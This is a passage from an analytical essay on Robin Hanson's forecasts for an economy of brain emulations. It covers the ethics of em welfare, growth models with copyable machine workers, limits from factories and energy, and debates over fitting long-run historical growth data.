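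Hanson's best argument for peace between humans and uploads is integration. In 1994 he wrote that short people don't rise up and kill tall people, because the two groups live and work together, and that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture. He therefore advised against banishing uploads or treating them as property. But in his later book, humans live far from the uploads' cities and think a thousand times more slowly. That is close to the separation he warned about, and retired uploads may be too weak a link between the two groups.

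Humans could lose their property through law as well as force. Bostrom points out that powerful competitors could obtain laws in their own favour. There could also be a moral case for redistribution. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds whose claims to resources would be stronger than any human's. If an em's welfare counts as much as a person's, it's hard to justify buying one human meal with money that could keep many ems alive.

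### Are many poor lives a good thing?

In a debate with Hanson, Hughes argued that only people who already exist have rights. Hanson later said that creating someone with a life worth living is a moral good, so any policy that raises em wages must be weighed against the vast number of such lives it would prevent. This is an old dispute in population ethics. If we add up welfare, a trillion lives worth 1 unit each are better than ten billion worth 50. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion", but Hanson says it "has never seemed repugnant to me".

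*For The People Who Are Still Alive*, another LessWrong post, takes the opposite view of copies. It describes a preference for making the largest possible proportion of one's future selves happy, without concern for having more of them. Someone with that preference would turn down most offers that make an em clan large.

People who accept Hanson's arithmetic still need to know whether em lives are worth living. He has some good reasons to think they are. Ems needn't suffer hunger, sickness or dirt, their virtual surroundings could be luxurious, and productive people tend to be happier. But selection favours ems who want to go on living and working, and it favours happiness only as far as happiness improves their work. It is possible to want something without enjoying it, as in addiction, so an em might sincerely say that it was glad to exist and still feel miserable most of the time. Its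 statement would also be weaker evidence than a human's, because ems who weren't glad to exist would have left few copies.

The short lives raise a separate problem, which is whether ending a copy amounts to a death. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As he notes, the survey didn't cover a copy that ends while its siblings carry on. Hanson, in *Ems Like Alters?*, expects people to accept such endings anyway, because morality has adapted to competition before: "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well." His prediction about attitudes doesn't make the practice right. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal, which would prove the germ fitter without making its victory good.

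Alexander accepts that a society of people who are happy to work 18 hours a day is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds. He would still oppose it, because he values more than security and contentment, and thinks people are entitled to defend their values even if those values are an accident of when they were born. Hanson asks readers who object to the em world to consider it from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he says he cannot confidently call them wrong if they still want to disown their descendants.

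All these arguments assume that ems have experiences. Caplan doubts that robots can be conscious, according to Hanson on Overcoming Bias. If ems are not conscious, their poverty harms nobody and even a trillion of them would have no value in themselves, so only biological humans can gain or lose.

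## How fast would an economy of copyable workers grow?

An economy that could manufacture its own workers would probably double every year or two, if machines could do nearly every job and nobody stopped the construction. Hanson's growth model gives a doubling time of 18 months, and later estimates from quite different data are close to that. He is better known for the faster figure in *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), where he expects the world economy to double "every month or faster". He gets that figure by extending the pattern of past jumps in growth, not from this model. Doubling that fast would require factories and power stations to reproduce themselves within weeks.

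### Hanson's model

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson starts from a textbook model in which output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, computers *M*, and all other capital *K*, including buildings, tools and education:

*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

The exponents measure how much each input matters. With α = 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. Hanson's one important change is to let labour come from two sources:

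*L* = *H* + *U*

*H* is human labour and *U* is the labour of machines that can replace people, such as uploads. The human population grows slowly regardless of economic growth. Machine workers are a kind of capital, so their number can grow as fast as investors will pay for them.

Someone who buys a computer at price *P* gives up interest at rate *I* on the money, and also loses value as newer computers get cheaper. If prices fall at rate *d*, the computer has to earn (*I* + *d*) × *P* a year to be worth buying. Investors can use the same hardware for ordinary computing or for a machine worker, so they shift money between the two until both earn the same. People compete with the machine workers for jobs, which gives the wage for both:

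wage = (*I* + *d*) × *P*

Suppose the hardware for one worker costs $100,000, interest is 5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, so that *d* is 0.347. The wage is then about $39,700 a year, and half that two years later. A higher interest rate would raise wages at every date, but they would still halve every two years. Before machine workers exist, wages are not tied to *P* in this way. Each worker earns a fixed share of output per worker, so wages rise with the economy.

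The growth rate *g* follows from how fast each input grows. If interest rates are steady, ordinary capital grows at the same rate as output. Computers grow faster, at *g* + *d*, because investors buy more of them as they get cheaper. While all workers are human, labour grows only at the rate of the human population, *h*. Writing *a* for the growth rate of technology,

*g* = *a* + α*h* + β*g* + γ(*g* + *d*)

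so that

*g* before = (*a* + α*h* + γ*d*) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machines do the work, labour also grows at *g* + *d*, and the human population drops out:

*g* after = (*a* + (α + γ)*d*) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years:

before: 0.0207 / 0.48 = 4.3 percent

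after: 0.1036 / 0.23 = 45 percent

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 45 percent compounds to 57 percent over a full year. The number of machine workers doubles faster than output, about every ten months, so output per worker keeps falling while total output rises.

### What the 18 months depends on

In this model, most of the acceleration comes from falling computer prices, and copying alone does little for long-run growth. If prices stopped falling, *d* would be zero and growth with machine workers would be 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3 percent, the same as Hanson's figure for the economy without them. Growth would still surge temporarily while investors built the machine workforce.

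The first three rows of this table are Hanson's cases. The last two put slower price declines into his equation.

| Assumption | Growth rate with machine workers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 45% | 18 months |
| Human-only jobs keep a 5 percent share of output | 31% | 27 months |
| α, β and γ all a fifth higher | 152% | 5.5 months |
| Computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 2.8 years |
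| Computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

The slower price declines matter for ems because their main cost is memory, which has improved more slowly than processing power.

The third row shows the model's sensitivity in the other direction. Hanson raises the three exponents by a fifth and lowers technology growth so that the economy without machine workers still grows at its old rate. The exponents then sum to 0.924 instead of 0.77, which cuts the bottom of the fraction from 0.23 to 0.076. If they were 30 percent higher than in the main case, they would sum to slightly more than 1 and the model would have no steady growth rate.

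Hanson also tries a version in which general technology improves with cumulative output and computers get cheaper with cumulative use. He chooses the strength of both effects to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. Moving less than 4 percent of labour's share of output to computers, so that labour's share falls from 0.25 to 0.241, then cuts the doubling time to 13 months. Lowering the share to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without limit. I would expect a sound model of the economy to be less sensitive to such a small change. Hanson, who wanted conservative estimates, kept the version with fixed rates of progress as his main one.

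A further version lets computers take over jobs gradually, beginning with those where people have the smallest advantage. In Hanson's example, with jobs ranked by that advantage, it is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. Machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years if output per person meanwhile grows by 22 percent a year. With ordinary growth of about 3 percent, the same formula gives roughly six years, so the changeover is quick even if the economy hasn't yet accelerated.

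### Does doubling everything double output?

Because Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, doubling the workers, computers and other capital raises output by only about 70 percent. In many growth models, output would double too, since a second copy of every factory, with its own staff and equipment, should produce as much as the first. The main reason to doubt this is that nobody can copy land and natural resources.

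Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show how much depends on this assumption. They call growth explosive if world output rises in a year to more than 30 percent above its previous peak. One of their models has no technological progress and constant computer prices, but doubling the inputs does double output. The economy saves a share *s* of what it makes and spends the savings on digital workers, which cost *c* each to build, and on other capital. Long-run growth is then proportional to *s* / *c*^0.7, where 0.7 is labour's share of output. With figures for the American workforce and capital stock, growth passes 30 percent a year if

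*c* ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

At a savings rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000 per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu get almost the same figure for the cost of an AI worker that needs as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. So copying alone can produce explosive growth in this model, without the falling prices that Hanson's model needs.

Detailed emulations are far too expensive. At roughly $34,000 per H100, the 20,000 chips in the central estimate cost nearly $700 million. An em running at four times human speed could do the work of about four people, or perhaps a dozen if it rested less. The hardware would still cost at least $50 million per human worker replaced, which is thousands of times the limit. Hardware prices would have to halve about twelve times to reach that limit.

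Research could make growth explosive even if doubling the inputs didn't double output. In another of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, machines do the research as well as the production, and part of output pays for it. Growth then accelerates without limit if

returns to production + returns to research > 1

The first term is the sum of the exponents on everything that investment can produce. The second is the number of times that technology doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of research effort. The estimate used for the American economy is 0.32, which allows for ideas getting harder to find. Adding this to Hanson's 0.77 gives 1.09, which is more than 1, so even his cautious exponents would produce runaway growth if machines did the research and technology kept responding to research effort as it has in the past.

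*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, generalises this condition to an economy with several kinds of research. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if progress in any single field would not be enough. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other fields, and output becomes infinite within six years. The infinity, like Solomonoff's, shouldn't be taken literally. The more interesting result is that the simulation needs so little automation outside software. This may not carry over to ems, for which the returns to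 software research are unknown.

Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, has built some of the likely obstacles to growth into an interactive model, *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys computing power and research. The computing power determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers can do them, and the extra output funds the next round of investment. The obstacles include the added cost of expanding capital quickly, a limit on chip efficiency and, if users add it, a fixed input such as land. Users can also change how easily one kind of work substitutes for another, and the model's projections can differ greatly depending on the settings.

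*GATE* leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, which makes its growth estimates conservative. Its assumptions about decision-making are more optimistic, because a single benevolent planner chooses all investment and, unless users switch on uncertainty, foresees the results. To represent an em economy, modelers would need to replace the part that links computing power to new abilities, because more computing makes ems faster or more numerous but doesn't gradually add to the jobs they can do.

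### When some jobs still need people

In Hanson's model with human-only jobs, the economy keeps growing at 31 percent forever because his production function lets enough machine output make up for any shortage of human work. If instead a twentieth of the work could be done only by people, and nothing could replace it, everyone could move into those tasks and output could grow twentyfold. Further growth would then require more people or more automation.

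Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, uses the same one-in-twenty example in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He expects that someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks by the time the machine economy had grown twentyfold, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year.

The economist Matt Clancy thinks bottlenecks of this kind could keep growth at ordinary rates for much longer. *The Great Inflection?*, his 2023 debate with Besiroglu, discusses a model in which inventing anything requires many tasks. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks, which frees 1 percent more workers for the rest. But inventions also get harder, so each remaining task takes 1 percent more hours. The two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent, much as it did through a century in which machines took over dock work, assembly lines and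 arithmetic.

Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes around them, whereas an AI able to do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once. He also argued that people could copy digital workers in large enough numbers to get past partial bottlenecks. He estimated that if AI did 75 percent of all tasks, having ten times as many digital workers might have the same effect as doubling every human input.

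Besiroglu sees a 65 percent chance that, once AI can do the vast majority of human tasks, the economy will grow at least ten times as fast as it did over the past century for at least a decade. Clancy puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent. In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth will happen this century.

Clancy's model applies less strongly to ems than to AI that improves task by task, because a working em would have all of its original's mental skills from the start. But cooking, welding and laying pipes would still need good robot bodies.

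### How quickly can factories copy themselves?

Hanson assumes that people can build any kind of capital instantly, but factories take months or years to build. They also need steel, machine tools and power from other plants, which somebody has to build too.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast robots could multiply if AI directed them but robot technology did not improve. American factories produce goods worth about half their physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI and working around the clock would shorten this. A second method starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and would pay for itself in five months. This estimate lengthens to about a year after including the cost of new factories, which would be far more expensive than rented space in existing ones, and more expensive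 still if built in weeks. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Binder uses much more detailed data in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from the series behind his article. He starts with government input-output tables, which record what each American industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. He combines these with figures for each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. He models 398 industries, replaces human labour with $30,000 robots and data centres, and assumes no other new technology.

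If all output goes into expansion, the economy doubles every 1.2 years with factories working as they would in a national emergency, and every nine months if they run nonstop. These figures allow for poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels, and delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. If a plausible share of output goes to consumption instead, the economy doubles every 2.2 years in the first case and every 1.2 years in the second. Robots and computing that cost ten times as much would slow growth, but not drastically. At today's factory hours, and before allowing for delays and poorer ores, the economy would still double in just over two years.

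Binder's result is close to Hanson's, but the calculations are very different. Hanson's growth comes mostly from cheaper computers, while Binder's comes from reinvesting output that people now consume. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output because it lacks the workers to staff more factories.

The doubling times apply to an economy already focused on heavy industry. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machine tools, so Binder expects its first doubling to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods might rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

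A commenter on LessWrong thought that doubling the production of the most advanced chips every year could be harder than it appears from the tables. Binder answered that chips are too small a part of the total to hold back growth, and that expanding the industry's production can compensate for long lead times. However, he hadn't studied chip production in detail. Detailed emulations would need thousands of chips each, which would make chip production a far larger part of the total than he assumes.

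### What doubling in weeks would take

Construction delays are a nuisance at one doubling a year and close to fatal at one a month. Let *v* be the value of new capital that a unit of capital makes each year, and τ the delay before new capital starts work. Ignoring wear,

*g* = *v* × e^(−*g*τ)

With *v* = 1 and no delay, capital doubles in 8.3 months. A six-month construction delay raises that to just under a year. Doubling every month requires a *g* of 8.3 a year. With the same six-month delay, money spent on construction misses six doublings, a factor of 64, so capital would have to produce more than 500 times its own value every year. American factories produce about half their own value a year. An economy that doubles every month therefore has to build nearly everything it uses within a few weeks.

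Energy sets another limit. To double, a power system must generate the energy needed to build a second one. If the existing system alone would take a time *T* to do this, the doubling time is at least 0.69 × *T*, because new capacity also supplies energy as it is added. Monthly doubling therefore requires a *T* of 44 days or less. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder calculates that *T* would be 1.6 years for an economy running on present-day solar panels, which limits it to one doubling every 13 months.

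Much faster growth in solar power looks physically possible. Most of the material in a panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors, which is pointless if the stock of panels doubles every few weeks. Binder designs a system that lasts one year, with very thin panels, storage for the night and a thousand kilometres of transmission lines. It generates as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Adding the energy to build the factories, and the time that materials spend in processing and construction, gives a doubling time of at least 16 days. Across four such designs, the minimum doubling time is between about ten days and a month, even with twelve days of transport between consecutive steps. The panels rely on a type of cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

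In Binder's model, making energy completely free but leaving the rest of current technology unchanged cuts the shortest doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel become the limit. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with faster growth, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains and are hard to analyse from basic physics.

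Forethought approaches the same question through learning curves, which describe how costs fall as production accumulates. From data on other industries, it guesses that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and that the growth rate rises in steps. Four steps bring the doubling time down to 23 days:

| Robot doublings per step | Increase in robots before they double every 23 days | Time taken |
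|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-fold | 1.9 years |
| 3 | 4,096-fold | 5.6 years |
| 5 | about a million-fold | 9.4 years |

The middle row matches the learning curve of the whole economy. In that case, monthly doubling begins only after more than five years of slower growth. Learning curves might also flatten well before then, since past cost savings are weak evidence of how fast concrete can set.

Forethought uses animals to gauge how fast machines could eventually copy themselves. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so physics allows a complicated machine with a brain to reproduce that fast. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, and neither can build a chip factory. Some algae double in hours on little more than sunlight, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances. These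 examples make very fast self-copying machines believable in principle, but they don't show how an industrial economy could reach such speeds.

### Caplan's disbelief

Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2016 that the global economy "will never double in size annually, much less monthly". He expected political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks to prevent such growth, and said Hanson had nothing like the extraordinary evidence needed to claim otherwise. In the longer review that Hanson quotes in his reply, Caplan gave monthly doubling a prior probability near zero. In a later post, *Hanson's Predictions*, he agreed that an em economy would probably grow "much faster" than ours, but took this to mean a few extra percentage points a year.

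Hanson answered that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, and he suspects Caplan would have thought manned flight just as unlikely in 1850. Obstacles probably delayed farming and industry, but people eventually overcame them. Hanson expects regulation to delay the em economy too, and says his book is mainly about what happens afterwards.

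Two readers of Caplan's post defended the faster figures. Elias Hakansson thought it perfectly reasonable that hardware, electricity and buildings could double every month, but that is the claim in dispute. Yudkowsky asked what Caplan knew about molecular nanotechnology (building objects atom by atom) that its leading proponent, Eric Drexler, didn't. That is a fair question to ask someone who says "never", but a technology nobody has built is weak evidence for monthly doubling.

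Caplan's case is much stronger against monthly doubling than against annual doubling. Monthly doubling needs power systems, factories and supply chains unlike any that exist, while annual doubling needs only cheap machine workers and factories much like today's. Hanson's equation gives Caplan's few extra percentage points of growth only if hardware prices fall very slowly. Even if they halved only every 14 years, it would give growth of about 10 percent.

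Even if such rapid growth is physically possible, people may not allow it. The forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder's answer to the political objection is that the work would move to another country, which is also Hanson's answer to laws against copying. A country with 1 percent of world output that doubled every year would overtake the rest of the world combined in about seven years. To stop that, every country with enough land, energy and minerals to start would have to enforce restrictions, or the others would have to refuse to trade with any that didn't.

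## Does economic history point to another jump in the growth rate?

The world economy's growth rate has risen greatly in the past, so another jump is plausible. But history is a poor guide to how large the next jump would be or when it would come. Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every few weeks comes from curves he fitted to two million years of estimated output, and most of those estimates are guesses. The curves contain nothing about brain emulation, which he brings in with a separate argument.

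### Two million years in 54 points

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tries to describe all of human economic history with a few growth modes. He revised the paper several times, and the figures below come from the May 2000 version unless dated otherwise.

Hanson's data are estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Nobody measured this until recently, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated earlier values from population. In poor societies, population growth and income per head are roughly linearly related, so he could estimate income from population growth and multiply it by the number of people to get world product. Since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until about 1800, the older part of the series is little more than a population count. Hanson measures world product as the number of people it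 could support at subsistence.

De Long had taken his figures for dates before 10,000 BC from a single 1960 article. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. The finished series has 54 data points.

An exponential curve with a short doubling time can start far below a slower one and still overtake it. Hanson's simpler model adds four such curves together. The model he prefers blends three, using a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

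*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the output of the old mode, *y* is the output of the new one, and *a* sets how abruptly the new mode replaces the old. With *a* = 1 the formula is an ordinary sum. With a large *a* the economy switches suddenly to the faster mode, and with a small *a* growth speeds up over centuries. The best-fitting *a* is 2.4 for the shift to farming, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For the shift to industry it is 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

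| Mode | Doubling time in the four-curve sum | Largest from | Doubling time in the blended model | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No obvious name | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both models fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but they differ on the present. In the sum model, industry has been dominant for over a century and doubles every 15 years, about as fast as the world economy did in the twentieth century. In the blended model, the world is only halfway from farming to industry, and growth is still speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years.

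### From past jumps to a two-week doubling time

Hanson then assumes that the next jump will multiply the growth rate by about as much as an earlier one did. Hunting, farming and industry provide only two jumps, so he adds a third by treating the evolution of animal brains as a growth mode. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. If the next jump matches the one from hunting to farming, the blended model gives

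224,000 / 909 = 246

6.3 years / 246 = 9.4 days, or 1.3 weeks

| Past jump that the next one matches | Next doubling time in the blended model | Next doubling time in the four-curve sum |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to hunting | 2.1 weeks | about 5 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 1.3 weeks | about 3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 2.3 weeks | 1 year or 4 years |

The sum gives two answers in the last row because it splits the rise of industry into two smaller jumps, of about 15-fold and about fourfold. Hanson says the blended model suggests "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The estimate is precise because three ratios happen to be similar, and one of them compares brain size with human output.

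The dates are much less precise. If industry lasts for as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, the blended model puts the next jump in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as the brain era did, the model puts the jump in 2072. Another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120, and the four-curve sum gives dates from 1963 to 2162.

The forecast also changed from one version to the next. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to a mailing list, Hanson expected a doubling time between one month and four years, close to the range from the four-curve sum. By March 2000 he was describing a blended model, and in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* he predicted a doubling time of weeks. A later version of the paper has a shorter doubling time but more cautious wording. In May 2000 Hanson wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change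 within a century, to a doubling time "perhaps as short as two weeks". In the later text, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, the economy "could see" such a change, to a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". The later abstract states that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

*The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (Hanson 2004) narrowed this to between 7 and 16 days. The lower end seems to come from counting the expansion of the universe as another growth mode. Hanson has the distance between galaxies doubling every ten billion years, about 300 times more slowly than the size of the largest brains. Dividing 6.3 years by 300 gives just under eight days. It is hard to see why the expansion of the universe should affect a forecast of economic growth.

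The 6.3-year doubling time may also explain why the IEEE Spectrum article forecasts faster growth than its own figures support. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 to 250 gives 9 to 38 days, close to the week to a month that Hanson expects. But the 60 comes from comparing farming with a 15-year doubling time for industry, so he seems to have used 15 years to measure the last jump and 6.3 years to predict the next.

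### How well the models predict

Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. World product grew 37-fold, while the four-curve sum predicted 35-fold growth and the blended model only 22-fold. The four-curve sum, which came closer, allows a next doubling time of anywhere from three weeks to four years.

The blended model has also overpredicted growth since 2000. With the values in the table, it implies that world product grew 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for Coefficient Giving, finds that world product only doubled. This makes the 6.3-year doubling time harder to believe, though two decades that included a financial crisis can't refute a model that covers two million years. The two-week forecast depends on that doubling time.

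The growth rate of the hunting era is even less certain, because it rests on only three population figures, Hanson's two early ones and an estimate of four million people in 10,000 BC. If the early population of 10,000 lived 200,000 years ago instead of two million, the hunting population doubled about every 22,000 years. Growth would then have sped up about 24-fold with farming, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of three months.

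Hanson's explanation of the jumps also points to slower growth. He suggests that a new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and keeps growing at roughly the same rate while it takes over. For example, scientific journals were already doubling every 15 years or so in the eighteenth century, when world product took about a century to double. He mentions computer hardware as a modern candidate; it was doubling every one to two years. If computing took over the economy at that rate, the economy would double in close to the 18 months given by his model of machine workers, dozens of times slower than the historical pattern suggests.

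### A smoothly accelerating curve

The main alternative to a series of jumps is a single curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. A bigger population has more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output supported more people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The date was partly a joke. Slate Star Codex's *1960* recounts that population stopped following the curve almost as soon as they published, because people began to have fewer children than they could support.

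Roodman fits a similar curve to world output since 10,000 BC. Without its random part, and ignoring depreciation, his equation is

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, every doubling takes less time than the last and output becomes infinite at a definite date. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the one before. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. The next three would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and output would become infinite around 2060.

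Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 2031 to 2063. The date is this early because his fitted curve puts growth at about 6.5 percent a year by 2019, well above the real rate. His full model adds random shocks, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift later history by centuries. He hoped the shocks would make infinite output merely possible, but it remains practically certain in the model. Roodman doesn't believe output will actually become infinite. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could take off or collapse.

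When Hanson fitted an accelerating curve of this kind, its average error was 10 percent and it became infinite in 2004. Comparing that curve with his own models favours his models too much. The blended model has eight adjustable numbers (three starting levels, three growth rates and two values of *a*), while a simple accelerating curve has two or three, so the blended model ought to fit better even if it is wrong.

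Roodman's test of his own model gives Hanson more support. For each date, he fitted the model to the data up to that point and compared the next observation with the model's simulated futures. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Nineteenth-century growth therefore looks like a real break with the past. The four observations since 1990 were all unusually low, which counts against the view that smooth acceleration will continue.

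The recent slowdown may not be a temporary departure from either pattern. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grows by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage, across countries and periods. Its percentage growth rate would then fall as countries became richer. This evidence covers only the industrial era, so it doesn't rule out a jump to a different growth pattern.

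### Garfinkel's critique

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argues that the ancient data are too poor to support an accelerating curve. The population estimates economists commonly use for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an old book. Hanson's series uses the same estimates, and those years cover about two-thirds of the time between the rise of farming in his blended model and the Industrial Revolution. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) calls the method behind all six population datasets it considers "educated guess-work". Roodman quotes the compilers of the most widely used one as saying that they had "pulled numbers out of the sky", though "not often".

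Garfinkel also tested whether growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. Using population data up to 1700, he found that *B* could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, a range consistent with steady exponential growth. Adding later data makes *B* clearly positive, but a history with no growth until 1700 and steady 2 percent growth afterwards would do the same. He concludes that a single change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

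Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against *B* = 1, the value in an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, even though any value above zero leads to an explosion. Garfinkel accepted this. The range he found before 1700 includes positive values, so his test shows that the old data can't settle the question.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended smooth acceleration at more length. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but thought that discarding them should make people less certain about both accounts. If the economy grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would mean 13,000-fold growth, far more than anyone thinks happened, so growth must have sped up during the farming era. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and the economy only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold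 growth, which is believable. An error of that size is quite possible, so the case for acceleration within the farming era is weak.

Christiano's better evidence is the period since 1500, when growth clearly rose over several centuries instead of switching from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel answered that a transition between two kinds of economy could easily look like that, especially since potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World's population an unusual boost at the start. Garfinkel finds separate eras plausible because the sources of growth in each seem so different. For example, nomadic foragers couldn't build up much capital, and farming economies relied on plants for most of their energy. Christiano asked why so many things would have changed at once, and Garfinkel admitted that the explanations are never quite satisfying.

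Archaeology doesn't settle the matter either. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor", but says his model predicts a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago. He cites new finds suggesting that complex tools and farming villages began earlier and developed more gradually than archaeologists once thought. Those finds count against a sudden creative revolution 50,000 years ago, but they fit Roodman's curve as well as Hanson's.

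Both accounts allow for explosive growth this century, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, points out in the Cold Takes post, so the choice between them matters less for the future than it might seem. He sees no strong reason, however, for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. A cruder way to estimate the chance of another jump is to count the past jumps and ignore their sizes. By Hanson's figures, world product has doubled about 27 times since hunting began, with two jumps, or about a 7 percent chance per doubling. At 19 years per doubling, the chance of another jump within a century is about one in three. Two jumps are very little evidence, but the pattern probably can't support a stronger conclusion.

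### Where emulation comes in

Past output figures can't identify the next technology, so Hanson arrives at emulation by elimination. Rich countries spend only a few percent of their income on each of farming, mining, energy and transport, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them would not change the whole economy much. He makes the same point about advanced nanotechnology, which would mainly cut the cost of manufacturing capital. Wages, by contrast, make up about two-thirds of income. He argues that only something that replaces human labour could speed up the whole economy at once.

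This is a sensible way to look for possible causes of the next jump, though it might have failed before the last one. In 1700 most of the economy was farming, so someone using the same reasoning would have expected the jump to come from better farming instead of factories and science.

When the programmer Hal Finney posted Hanson's 2004 essay to a mailing list, he noticed that Hanson had argued elsewhere that no single technology was likely to raise growth quickly, because the world economy takes so long to absorb even something as useful as the computer. The essay partly answers this. Computers have mostly helped people do their jobs, but machines that could do almost every job would free the economy from the slow growth of the human population. Factories and power stations would still take time to build.

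Hanson's argument so far applies to any machine that can replace people. He chose emulation in 2004 because he thought it was likely within about 50 years, whereas software able to do most human work might take centuries to write at the rate AI was progressing. He based this choice on his view of the two technologies, not on the growth data.

The accelerating curve is more closely connected to emulation. If growth stopped accelerating because richer people no longer had more children, workers whose numbers rose with output could restore the old feedback between population and ideas. Those workers could be ems or AI systems capable of research. Whether growth would then accelerate as it once did depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which we can't learn from population estimates for 5000 BC.

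## Would the transition begin suddenly, and how soon would superhuman AI follow?

The first useful emulation could appear suddenly, because a brain model that is almost right may be useless. Whether the economy then changed suddenly would depend mostly on how cheap computers had become by then. Superhuman AI might follow within weeks or take decades. Hanson estimates a year or two, but his estimate relies on the economy doubling every month.

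### The usefulness threshold

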